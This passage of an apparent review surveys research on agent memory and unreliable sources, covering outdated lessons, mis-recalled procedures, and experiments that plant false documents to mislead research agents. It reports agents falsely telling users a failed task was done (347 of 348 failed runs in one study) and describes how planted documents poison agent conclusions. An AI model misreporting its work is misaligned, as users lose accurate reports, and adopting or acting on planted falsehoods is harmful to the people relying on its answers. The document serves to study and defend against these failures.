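Wrong and out-of-scope lessons caused 13 failures when the lessons had links to the runs and 26 when they did not. With WikiTrace, which includes the links, the agent failed 4.5 percent of the tasks it had previously solved. This rate, called Regression, was 6.5 percent for the same lessons without links and 9.7 percent for an unguided rerun. Good lessons can reduce regressions below the rerun's level by making the agent more consistent. The three older methods had about as many regressions as the rerun, or more. WikiTrace's Gain,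 the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solved, was 35 points above the rerun's, compared with 27 points for the lessons without links and 7 to 14 points for the older methods.

The lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points, and adding links raised it by another 3.2, for a total of 10.7. The improvement varied by task. On unseen Minecraft crafting tasks, the score rose from 56.3 without memory to 81.3 with WikiTrace. On customer service for a shop, it rose only from 86.8 to 88.2, which is less than the variation between trials.

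In the simulated text worlds, the agent opened records of earlier runs in 22 percent of its attempts at easy tasks and 44 percent of its attempts at hard ones. WikiTrace's lead over the version without links was larger in those attempts, but it also led in attempts where the agent opened none. The agent decided when to look, and its prompt was also different, so reading the records may not explain all of the 3.2-point lead.

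Checking a lesson against the original run is a good way to catch one that the run never supported, but a poor way to catch one that is outdated, because an outdated lesson will still match an old run that succeeded.

### Lessons that have gone out of date

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a tool changes without producing an error. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar field for a meeting's participants is "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In another pair, 1 is the highest priority in one version and the lowest in the other. The services accept requests in the old form and return the normal confirmation. If an agent sends "attendees" to the version that uses "guests", the calendar saves a meeting with no participants.

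The agent first completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. For comparison, it also did the second task without earlier experience. A program checked what the service had stored. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six models, none of which were among the leading models at the time.

| How the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
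|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition lists the new field or value | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Only the documentation lists it | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Only the documentation explains what a number means | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Nothing explains what the number means | 63 | 100 | 23 |

The last row shows that experience can help or hurt. Without it, the agents assumed the usual meaning of the number and were right 63 percent of the time. Experience from an earlier task on the same version raised this to 100 percent, while experience from a task on the other version lowered it to 23 percent.

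The result in the first row is harder to excuse, because the correct field name was in front of the agents but they had stopped checking. When only the documentation explained a number, agents without experience searched the documentation first in 70 percent of runs, but agents with experience almost never did. One model's reasoning mentioned that a field had disappeared from the definition, but the model used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When complete documentation was available, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done.

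#### Conversations, notes and skills

In these tests the agent could see its whole earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues also tried three forms of memory that carry over to a new session: a file of the agent's notes, the three most relevant entries from that file, and a reusable script with a note. The final task referred to something in the earlier one, such as "my review panel", so the agent could rarely succeed without memory. The last column shows how often agents with outdated experience searched the documentation before making a change.

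| Form of memory | Success, current experience | Success, outdated experience | Searched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 100 | 47 | 2 |
| File of notes | 99 | 72 | 24 |
| Three relevant entries | 96 | 76 | 34 |
| Script and note | 91 | 61 | 27 |

Outdated experience did less damage in the form of notes, and agents with notes checked the documentation far more often. Xu and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that notes leave out details. Between 27 and 40 percent of the note files did not record the old field or value, so the agent may have had to look it up. But 92 percent of the notes that came with a script did record it, and agents with those notes searched about as often, so missing details can't be the whole explanation. It may also be easier to copy a complete, successful call from a few lines above than to act on a sentence in a file.

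Having more earlier tasks in the conversation lowered the success rate of agents with outdated experience, from 46 percent with one task to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten.

#### Warnings and checks

Xu and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by adding to the agent's instructions or its request. All the agents in this table had outdated experience in their conversation. The incomplete documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning.

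| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 23 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50 | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29 | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91 | 69 |

Telling the agents about the update had little effect. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation made things worse. The agents followed it in the first task, where they read the old documentation, and ignored it in the second. The same instruction worked almost perfectly when it was placed next to the request and the documentation contained the answer.

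Checking the result was the only remedy that worked well in both conditions. The agents still made the old call first, then read back what the service had stored and corrected it. With complete documentation, this took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for an agent whose experience was current. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every change it made without being told to, and outdated experience did not harm its performance when the tool's definition or the documentation revealed that the tool had changed. The remedy depends on having a result to inspect. An agent can see in a calendar that a meeting has no participants, but a search agent with outdated advice about where to look gets no sign that a better page exists.

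An experiment with invented histories suggests a simpler remedy. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step too, and 88 percent succeeded after a change. Ending a stored workflow with a check might therefore protect agents when the workflow goes out of date, although the researchers did not test this with workflows that an agent had written. They conclude instead that studies with tidy, invented histories underestimate the harm.

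The results show that an agent can do worse with a correct memory than with no memory. The services were small and each change affected only one detail, so the results don't show how often real agents fail this way.

#### Old commands in recalled runs

An agent can also copy an outdated command that no longer works. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents memories of successful runs in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, that used an older format for some commands. With Qwen2.5-14B, success on 134 tasks fell from 72.4 percent without memory to 20.1 percent with these memories. The success rate fell from 87.3 to 69.4 percent with a larger version of the model, and from 78.4 to 59.7 percent with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

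Cutting the recalled runs from about 15,000 tokens to about 2,000 raised the smaller model's score only to 23.1 percent, which suggests that length was not the main problem. Rewriting 19 of 877 lines into the current format raised the score to 82.1 percent, nearly 10 points above the model's score without memory. A few outdated commands had made the old runs harmful, although almost everything else in them was still useful.

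Li, Zhang and colleagues made the correction with a fixed list of old commands and their replacements. This method takes little work and is reliable when someone knows what has changed, but it can't help with a change nobody has noticed.

### True lessons in the wrong place

An accurate, current lesson can still be the wrong one to recall. Systems usually choose lessons by similarity, and instructions for opposite tasks can look very similar. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies.

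Their system, STRATA, tries to separate such tasks by labelling the operation and the object. It scores a stored lesson as

0.40 × similarity of content + 0.25 × similarity of goal + 0.30 × overlap of labels + 0.05 × overlap of words,

and ignores lessons that score below 0.35. Suppose the heating and cooling procedures have a content similarity of 0.9, a goal similarity of 0.8 and a word overlap of 0.5. They share one label, "tin", out of three, so the label overlap is a third. The score is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025, or about 0.69. The labels lower the score, but the agent still recalls the wrong procedure.

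The worst failure came from another system in the comparison, Hermes, an agent harness with built-in memory. ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, can give negative scores for harmful actions. On its tasks about finding a living thing, Hermes scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved them. According to Zhu and colleagues, Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for an opposite goal, and the agent followed it step by step. Over the whole suite, Hermes scored 48.3 and 55.8 with the two models, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 without memory.

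STRATA's remedy is to link opposite procedures, so that when the agent recalls one, it also sees the other and a warning not to confuse them. Within STRATA, these links raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7 and the ALFWorld score from 89.5 to 98.6. They added only 1.8 points on WebArena, which has few opposite tasks. That pattern supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation, but the ScienceWorld suite has just 23 tasks, so 18 points is about four tasks. The researchers also supplied the opposites by hand, and listed only two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete. Neither pair is obviously related to finding a living thing, so the improvement doesn't show that the warnings would have prevented Hermes's failure.

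Recalled procedures are dangerous partly because agents tend to copy them. Xiong and colleagues named this tendency experience-following, according to Xu and colleagues. When a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output resembles the stored output, and any error in the stored output spreads to the new task. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in details that made no difference. When only the documentation described the calendar's fields, agents with experience wrote a meeting's start time in the same format as before in every run, compared with 77 percent of runs for agents without experience.

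### Withholding doubtful lessons

When an agent copies what it recalls, the system can sometimes protect it by recalling nothing. The simplest way to do this is to require a high similarity score, but Song and colleagues found that this discards too many good lessons. They tested it on 752 WebArena queries, counting a lesson as suitable if it came from the same task template. A strict threshold correctly recalled nothing for 72.2 percent of the queries that had no suitable lesson, but it found a suitable lesson for only 33.3 percent of the queries that had one. Hippo fetches the five most similar lessons and lets a model pick one or none. It correctly recalled nothing for 62.0 percent of the first group and found a suitable lesson for 75.2 percent of the second.

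Kim and colleagues had less success when a model chose among candidate lessons for coding tasks. The lessons came from other benchmarks, so it was much harder to tell which one would fit. Song and colleagues compared only the choices of lesson and did not rerun the agent to see how many more tasks it would complete.

Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, applies a stricter rule to questions about long texts and conversations. The agent first answers without any lesson. A lesson may then change the answer only if it passes four checks:

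- It suits the kind of material. Advice to look for the latest event may help with a conversation but mislead in a novel.
- It preserves the kind of answer that the question asks for. Advice to be brief helps with "where" questions but can remove the reason from an answer to "why".
- It stays within the evidence. For example, it may not reduce a full date to a year or add a year that nothing supports.
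- Lessons of the same type have improved answers in other test cases.

If a lesson fails any check, the system keeps its original answer. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, this system had an F1 score of 60.4 with GPT-4o-mini. R2Mem, which chooses lessons to reuse by relevance alone, scored 53.9, slightly below the 54.5 scored by GAM, a search system. Many of the corrections concerned the form of an answer, such as an exact date or a missing phrase, and these corrections raise word-overlap scores such as F1.

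The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On 300 questions about long stories, the rule changed 16 answers and raised the score from 38.7 to 39.4. On HotpotQA with the shortest of three text lengths, the system changed no answers but scored 2.2 points above GAM, so the lessons can't have produced that lead. Li also defined the types of lesson in advance, and the models were old. The results are better evidence that a cautious rule does little harm than that it can recognise a bad lesson an agent has written for itself.

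## Experiments that plant misleading sources

To study errors caused by bad sources rather than bad guidance, researchers change the documents an agent finds and keep its task the same. Three experiments from 2026 provide most of the evidence. None gave its agents lessons from earlier runs, so they measure the problem that stored guidance would have to solve.

*DRNoise* (2026) adds one false document to a collection that still contains the true records. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserts up to five false documents into ordinary web results. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a model that writes a new document for every query. Together, the experiments cover four conditions that call for different behaviour.

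| What the agent finds | What it should do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant results | Change the query | Rousseau and colleagues, low relevance |
| A false source beside true ones | Compare them | *DRNoise*; Zhu and colleagues, one document; Rousseau and colleagues, half of documents false |
| Several false sources that agree | Look for evidence that does not depend on them | Zhu and colleagues, two to five documents |
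| No true source | Admit that it can't answer | Rousseau and colleagues, all documents false |

The conditions overlap a little, because an agent that gets only irrelevant results also has no true source. However, nothing it reads points to a wrong answer.

### One false summary among true records

The 100 tasks in *DRNoise* resemble office research. In one, the agent has to name the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived by their deadlines. No document states the answer, Brindle Components. The agent has to work it out from a directory of supplier codes, a list of certification expiry dates, and records of when each shipment was due and when it arrived. A second set of records, which uses payment accounts and gate times, leads to the same answer.

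In the misleading version of the task, the collection also contains a short trade publication article that names Orison Fabrication, without evidence, as the supplier that met both conditions. All the true records are still available, and they show that Orison did not qualify.

The researchers wrote the tasks and documents by hand and mixed them into the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and the agent could take up to 100 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks an agent had solved without the false document, and shows how many of these it answered with the planted falsehood when the document was present.

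| Model | Without false document | With false document | Drop in points | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 61.3 |

Four models lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had answered few questions correctly to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70 to 22 percent in MiroFlow, a different research agent, so the problem is not specific to one harness. That 48-point drop is smaller, but it comes from a single run with different limits, so it doesn't show that MiroFlow is more robust. All five models are older or smaller than the leading ones at the end of 2026, which may do better.

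#### Where the agent stops checking

In one task, the agent has to find the code name for a certain experiment at a certain temperature. It must first find the experiment's archive key and then use the key to look up the name. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 made four searches and correctly answered "Blue Heron".

With the false document in the collection, the first search returned five documents. One was the false summary, which gave the name as "Silver Larch". The other four were true records, including the list that matches keys to names. The results did not include the record that connects the experiment to a key, so either name could still have been right. The second search returned the same five documents, and GPT-5.4 then stopped and answered "Silver Larch".

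GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. The share of tasks in which it found one complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 percent. Yet it found at least one true record in every task, so it had usually started searching in the right direction before it stopped.

*DRNoise* includes a simple model of this failure. Suppose an agent has seen the false answer and needs *m* more searches to find the evidence against it. If it stops with probability *s* before each search, and otherwise always makes progress, it gives the false answer with probability

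1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If an agent has a 20 percent chance of stopping before each search and needs four more, it has a 59 percent chance of stopping too early. A higher limit on searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. The researchers did not estimate *s* or *m* for real agents.

An agent can also give the false answer without stopping early. In another supplier task, GPT-5.4 made nine searches with the false document and five without it. By the seventh search, it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions. It also had a record showing that Rook Machining, the supplier in the false summary, had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The ninth search returned the record of the late delivery again, but the agent still answered "Rook Machining". The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't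 show how common each failure is.

#### What reduced the damage

The researchers then changed one thing at a time with GPT-5.4. In the comparison run, the model solved 81 tasks without the false document and 12 with it. It gave the planted answer in 87 of the 88 tasks it got wrong when the document was present.

| Change | Tasks solved with the false document (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 |
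| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 |
| False claim in a hedged, anonymous forum post | 35 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 |
| True answer stated directly in another report | 63 |
| All records placed in the prompt | 91 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually weigh the evidence correctly when it didn't have to search for it. A general reminder to verify helped much less than an instruction that named the danger. But whoever wrote the specific instructions knew that the summaries were false and the records true. If the records were outdated and the summary correct, the same instructions could lead the agent to the wrong answer. The results also don't show that an agent could learn such a rule from its own runs.

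*DRNoise* makes the true answer hard to find and the false one easy, whereas many true answers on the web are stated plainly on some page. The 12 percent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for ordinary questions. In the row with a direct true report, GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could otherwise solve.

### False conclusions in long reports

Zhu and colleagues tested agents that write long reports instead of short answers. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent a false conclusion for each. The model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion, in four styles for each of 15 made-up publishers, five at each of three levels of authority. This produced 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in total, of which 5,933 passed the study's checks.

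In one task, the question is how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field when its orientation is unknown. The false conclusion is that the chemistry program Gaussian added a keyword in 2024 that solves the problem, and that 92 percent of research groups in the area have adopted it. One version of the planted document looks like a paper abstract, and another is a short post with hashtags.

The researchers ran two research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. They counted a report as reaching the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it. No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7 percent did when the researchers planted a single one. The next table shows the rate for each type of document when they planted up to three.

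| Apparent authority | Reports with the false conclusion | Style | Reports with the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0% | Paper | 61.0% |
| Medium | 57.7% | Blog | 53.0% |
| Low | 46.2% | News | 44.0% |
| | | Social post | 37.5% |

Authority here means only the publisher's name and web address, because the instructions required equally good writing at every level of authority. The agents were therefore somewhat sensitive to who had published a claim, but they still adopted nearly half of the conclusions from the least authoritative publishers. The effect of style is harder to interpret, because a paper contains more figures and supporting detail than a post, and these may have made it more persuasive in addition to its academic look.

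Timing mattered more than either. The share of reports that adopted the conclusion was 40.5 percent when the false documents appeared in the first search, and 85.5 percent when they appeared at the end of the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Later research can contradict or displace documents that arrive early. The position of the false documents within a list of results made almost no difference. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, mention another study, DeepHalluBench, in which agents instead favoured evidence that they saw early or repeatedly.

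#### Finding a false document and believing it

An agent may reach few false conclusions because it rejects the planted documents or because it never finds them. To separate these explanations, Zhu and colleagues split the rate of false conclusions into two factors that multiply to give it. The first is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document, and the second is the share of those tasks in which it adopted the document's conclusion. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 55 percent for WebThinker (0.72 × 0.764) and 76 percent for DeerFlow (0.94 × 0.809). WebThinker's rate was lower mainly because its searches returned false documents in fewer tasks.

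The models could recognise the documents as false. Before the experiment, five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. When asked to write a report instead of checking a document, the three agent models endorsed the documents' conclusions in 50 to 76 percent of cases.

An instruction to treat information as unverified during the research until reliable evidence supported it lowered DeerFlow's rate from 60–76 percent, depending on the model, to 37–57 percent. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58 percent. Using both gave 15–62 percent, and with Intern-S1-Pro the combination did slightly worse than either remedy alone. The checking agent searched the same results, including the planted documents, so it could find apparent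 support for a false claim.

The researchers also tested a public product, Gemini Deep Research. They had no access to its search results, so they supplied the documents as user files and left its web search on. It adopted 54 percent of the conclusions from high-authority publishers but only 8 percent from low-authority ones, a much larger gap than the other agents showed. An agent may have good reason to trust a user's file more than a web page, so the 54 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would err on the open web.

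Other features of the design probably made the agents' task harder than usual. Each document's search preview had to state or imply the false conclusion, so an agent could absorb that conclusion without opening the page. Many of the conclusions also concern things that do not exist. An agent can usually check a wrong date against a correct one elsewhere, but it will find few pages that deny the existence of a newly invented keyword.

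### When false sources agree

Adding more false documents did little additional harm in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The rate was 54.7 percent with one document, 59.5 with two, 61.0 with three, 60.3 with four and 58.3 with five. Gemini Deep Research was an exception. Its rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three, but did not clearly rise after that.

Two other experiments found a similar pattern. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a made-up claim 88.1 percent of the time when one of the top ten search results supported it, and at least 98 percent of the time when five or more did. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) varied the number of publishers but kept the number of reports at three. Agents treated a false claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases when all the reports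 came from one publisher, and in 47 of 60 when they came from several connected publishers.

These agents seem to accept a claim with little or no agreement between sources. One false page misled them so often that more pages could add little. An agent that required a second source might respond quite differently to five agreeing pages, but these experiments did not test one.

### Search results of controlled quality

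Rousseau and colleagues separated three faults that often occur together on real websites. For every query, the model Gemma-4-31B wrote one document of about 100 words. The researchers varied whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was true, changing one of these at a time. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus.

Documents that looked untrustworthy were still true. One opened with "OMG you won't believe" but described Debussy's orchestral music accurately. Irrelevant documents were accurate passages about other subjects, such as a siege of Sparta. Some false documents were absurd, such as one that described Debussy as a Baroque composer who refused to use orchestral colour.

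The table shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones, when every document had the fault in question. In the remaining runs, the agent said it didn't know, used up its 100 searches or failed to give an answer in the right format. Search-R1 and SpiqaDR are small models trained specifically to search.

| System | Good documents | Untrustworthy look | Irrelevant | False |
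|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 82.8 / 13.8 | 76.0 / 10.2 | 23.2 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 44.0 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |

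Accuracy alone is misleading in the second column of results. Search-R1 kept its score by ignoring obvious signs of a bad website, which worked only because the content was true. GPT-5 mini at high effort lost 30 points because it kept looking for something better until it had no searches left. On the real web, that caution would sometimes prevent an error.

The researchers therefore devised a score that also rewards an agent for not answering. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Not answering earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that were trustworthy, times the share that were relevant, times the share that were true. Averaged over the three kinds of bad documents, GPT-5 mini at high effort scored 0.96 and Search-R1 scored 0.37, although Search-R1 gave more correct answers. But an agent that runs out of searches gets the same score as one that admits it doesn't know, and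 a user would much prefer the admission.

#### How agents changed their queries

Some agents changed how they searched depending on what was wrong with the documents. GPT-5 nano put an exact phrase in quotation marks in about 30 percent of its queries when the documents were good, and in about 50 percent when they were all irrelevant. When the documents looked untrustworthy, the GPT-5 models and a system called DR-Tulu named a specific source, such as Wikipedia, more often, and used words such as "official" slightly more often. When the documents were irrelevant, they named sources less often than usual and focused on the subject.

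These reactions are sensible, but they could not succeed here because the simulator set each document's quality before writing the text, regardless of the query. An agent that asked for an official source got another junk page. The experiment can therefore show whether agents notice a fault and try something else, but not whether their new queries would have found a better page.

Detecting a fault also did not guarantee a better answer. When all the documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR flagged this in nearly 80 percent of the sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of those on HotpotQA. It still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly.

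#### True and false documents together

When half of the documents were false, GPT-5 nano at medium effort answered 66.5 percent of questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 51.0 percent, far more than when all of them were false. The simulator wrote each false document separately, so the errors seldom matched, while the true documents all drew on the same evidence. An agent could therefore look for the answer that recurred across searches, although this would fail if the false sources agreed. If each search for a fact has an even chance of returning the truth, the true answer appears at least twice in 50 percent of cases after three searches and in 81 percent after five.

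In a check of 50 documents, people judged the ones meant to be true to contain errors in 13 of 69 cases. Some wrong answers in the "good" condition may come from such errors.

### When no source has the answer

When agents had only false documents, their correct answers came almost entirely from what the models had learned in training. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 mini at medium effort got 60 percent right with false documents and 65.5 percent with no search. BrowseComp-Plus is a better test because the models rarely know its answers. With only false documents there, the 12 systems averaged 0.3 percent correct. They gave a wrong answer 41.3 percent of the time and said they couldn't answer 33.5 percent of the time.

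Agents do better when the true source is missing than when someone has planted a false one. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the passages that supported the answers to 400 questions in each of three sets. Its two search agents declined to answer in 77 and 83 percent of cases on average and gave wrong answers in 13 and 8 percent. Rousseau and colleagues used different models and questions, but their tests showed a difference in the same direction. SpiqaDR declined to answer 38.0 percent of the time with irrelevant documents and 15.2 percent with false ones.

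When a question has no answer, an agent usually has to infer that from failed searches. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examined the documents that five models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents contained any sign that the answer was unknown or did not exist.

### Citations in public products

All these experiments used planted or altered material. Audits of public products use real web pages, but they check whether the cited page supports the claim, which is a different question. A report that named Orison Fabrication and cited the trade article would pass such an audit.

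*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit. It put 303 questions to nine public search and research products in August 2025, without planting documents or giving the products any lessons. A model split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every listed source. The table covers the five products in their research modes. The first column of figures counts statements relevant to the question that no listed source supported, and the second counts citations that supported the statement they were attached to.

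| Product | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

These figures are rough. The judging model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62 on 100 checks), and the study's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent instead of 50.3. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so if 58 percent of the citations were accurate, more than 2.5 percent of its relevant statements should probably have had support.

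The closest successor is *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which also audits commercial research agents. It finds that their links usually work and lead to pages on the right topic, and warns that working, relevant links can hide factual errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers three open-weight models on biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Results depend heavily on the questions and the judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search.

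Agents may also cite pages they have seen only in part. Sharma and Suchdev had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times. The agent could open any page it found, but it wrote every report from search results alone and cited an average of 35 sources in each.

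## What guidance can and cannot do about unreliable sources

Lessons from earlier runs might have protected some of the agents misled by planted documents, such as those that stopped searching too early. But there is a limit to how well lessons can protect agents from bad sources, which follows from information theory alone.

### The information limit

Let *Y* be the true answer to a question. Let *E* be all the evidence that the agent could reach with its tools, including pages it never opens, and let *G* be the guidance it has stored from other tasks. The question and the model's own knowledge stay fixed throughout. The argument has two premises:

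1. The agent's answer depends only on *E*, *G* and random choices that have nothing to do with *Y*.
2. *G* is independent of *Y* and *E* together, so knowing the guidance doesn't change the probability of any combination of answer and evidence.

It follows that no use of *G* can give the agent more information about *Y* than *E* contains.

Information here means *I*(*Y*; *E*), the average amount by which learning *E* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, measured in bits. If four suppliers are equally likely to be the answer, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Records that rule out two of them provide 1 bit. An article that is equally likely to name any of the four, regardless of which is correct, provides no information.

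The proof takes three steps:

1. The information in the evidence and the guidance together is *I*(*Y*; *E*, *G*) = *I*(*Y*; *E*) + *I*(*Y*; *G* | *E*). The last term is what the guidance adds for someone who already has all the evidence.
2. By the second premise, that term is zero. Once *E* is known, *G* leaves the probabilities of the possible answers unchanged.
3. The data-processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about the thing the data describe. Summarising, comparing and reasoning about documents can lose information about the answer but can't create any. The agent produces its answer *A* from *E* and *G*, so *I*(*Y*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *E*, *G*) = *I*(*Y*; *E*).

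A lesson about better queries does not remove this limit, because *E* already includes every page that a better query could find. The lesson helps the agent use more of *E*.

Too little information in the evidence also sets a minimum error rate. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies a standard result, Fano's inequality, to language models that answer multi-step questions. If 16 answers are equally likely (4 bits of uncertainty) and the evidence supplies 2 bits on average, the inequality implies that an agent will get at least 29 percent of such questions wrong, however good its guidance is.

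### A ceiling on accuracy

A simpler model shows how much room guidance has below the limit. Let *r* be the share of questions for which a truthful source is within reach, and let *c* be the chance that the agent finds that source and prefers it to the others. Ignoring lucky guesses and answers the model already knows,

accuracy = *r* × *c*.

If *r* is 0.7 and guidance raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.7, accuracy rises from 35 to 49 percent. Even perfect guidance, with *c* equal to 1, could not raise accuracy above 70 percent. The same improvement in *c* adds less when sources are worse: with *r* at 0.3, it adds 6 points instead of 14.

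Tests on clean collections can therefore overstate what guidance would add on the open web. The BrowseComp-Plus collection includes documents that support the correct answers, so *r* is close to 1. FINDER's largest gain there was 19.2 points. If only 70 percent of the questions had a truthful source and *c* improved by the same amount, the gain would be about 13 points. *DRNoise* also keeps truthful sources available, so its false documents lower only *c*, which guidance could in principle restore.

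Guidance can raise *c* considerably when the source is sound. In *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning*, Fu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had agents study one source repeatedly, such as a code repository or a tool's documentation, and store what they learned about how its parts fit together. This improved scores by up to 22.6 points over ordinary document search. But the method treats the source as the authority on facts and checks every stored note against it, so the notes will repeat any errors in the source.

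### When past tasks reveal which sources err

The second premise often fails in practice. Suppose two websites give different founding dates for a company, and one is right, but neither page shows which. An agent that guesses will be right half the time. If the first site was right in 90 percent of past disagreements, an agent that remembers this and trusts that site will be right 90 percent of the time.

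The sites' record alone gives no information about the founding date, but combined with the two pages it adds about half a bit. This is why the premise requires guidance to be independent of the answer and the evidence together. Similarly, ExpG's note that a hospital tool's "No appointments found" was inconclusive changes what the agent should conclude from that result. The sites' record still can't supply the right date if neither site has it.

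Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, showed that a system can build a record of each source's reliability without an answer key. Their system, RA-RAG, asks every source the same 200 questions and starts by giving all sources equal weight. It takes a weighted vote on each question, measures how often each source agreed with the result, adjusts the weights and repeats. If a source agrees with the vote on a share *w* of the questions it answers, its new weight is *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.

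One test question was when the eighth season of the series *Shameless* would start. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, which was correct, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote would choose 2018. RA-RAG chose 2017 because that answer had a weight of 4.34, against 1.48 for 2018. It had estimated the reliability of the 2017 source at 0.89 and that of the two 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32.

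Hwang and colleagues also tested RA-RAG with nine artificial sources that each gave correct answers either 90 or 10 percent of the time. On 1,400 new questions, majority voting did much worse once more than four of the sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG still performed well. RA-RAG probably depends on the unreliable sources making different mistakes. If most of them gave the same wrong answer, that answer would win the first vote, and the sources that gave it would gain weight.

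The estimates were also fairly accurate for real sources. For two politicians and an account on X, RA-RAG estimated that 17.5, 53.9 and 66.0 percent of their statements were true. The figures from fact-checks were 16.5, 60.6 and 73.8 percent.

#### Remembering which advisers to trust

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, tested a memory of how reliable each source is, at several levels of bad information. The sources were six language models that advised a central model. After each question, the system learned which advisers had been right and updated its estimate of each one's reliability on that kind of question. The system uses these estimates to reduce the attention the central model pays to less reliable advice, rather than giving them to the model as text.

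The system also decides whether to use the advice at all. Let κ be the model's chance of being right alone, ρ its chance when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the amount by which bad advice lowers its accuracy. If *T* is the estimated reliability of the best adviser, the expected accuracy with advice is

*T*ρ + (1 − *T*)(κ − δ).

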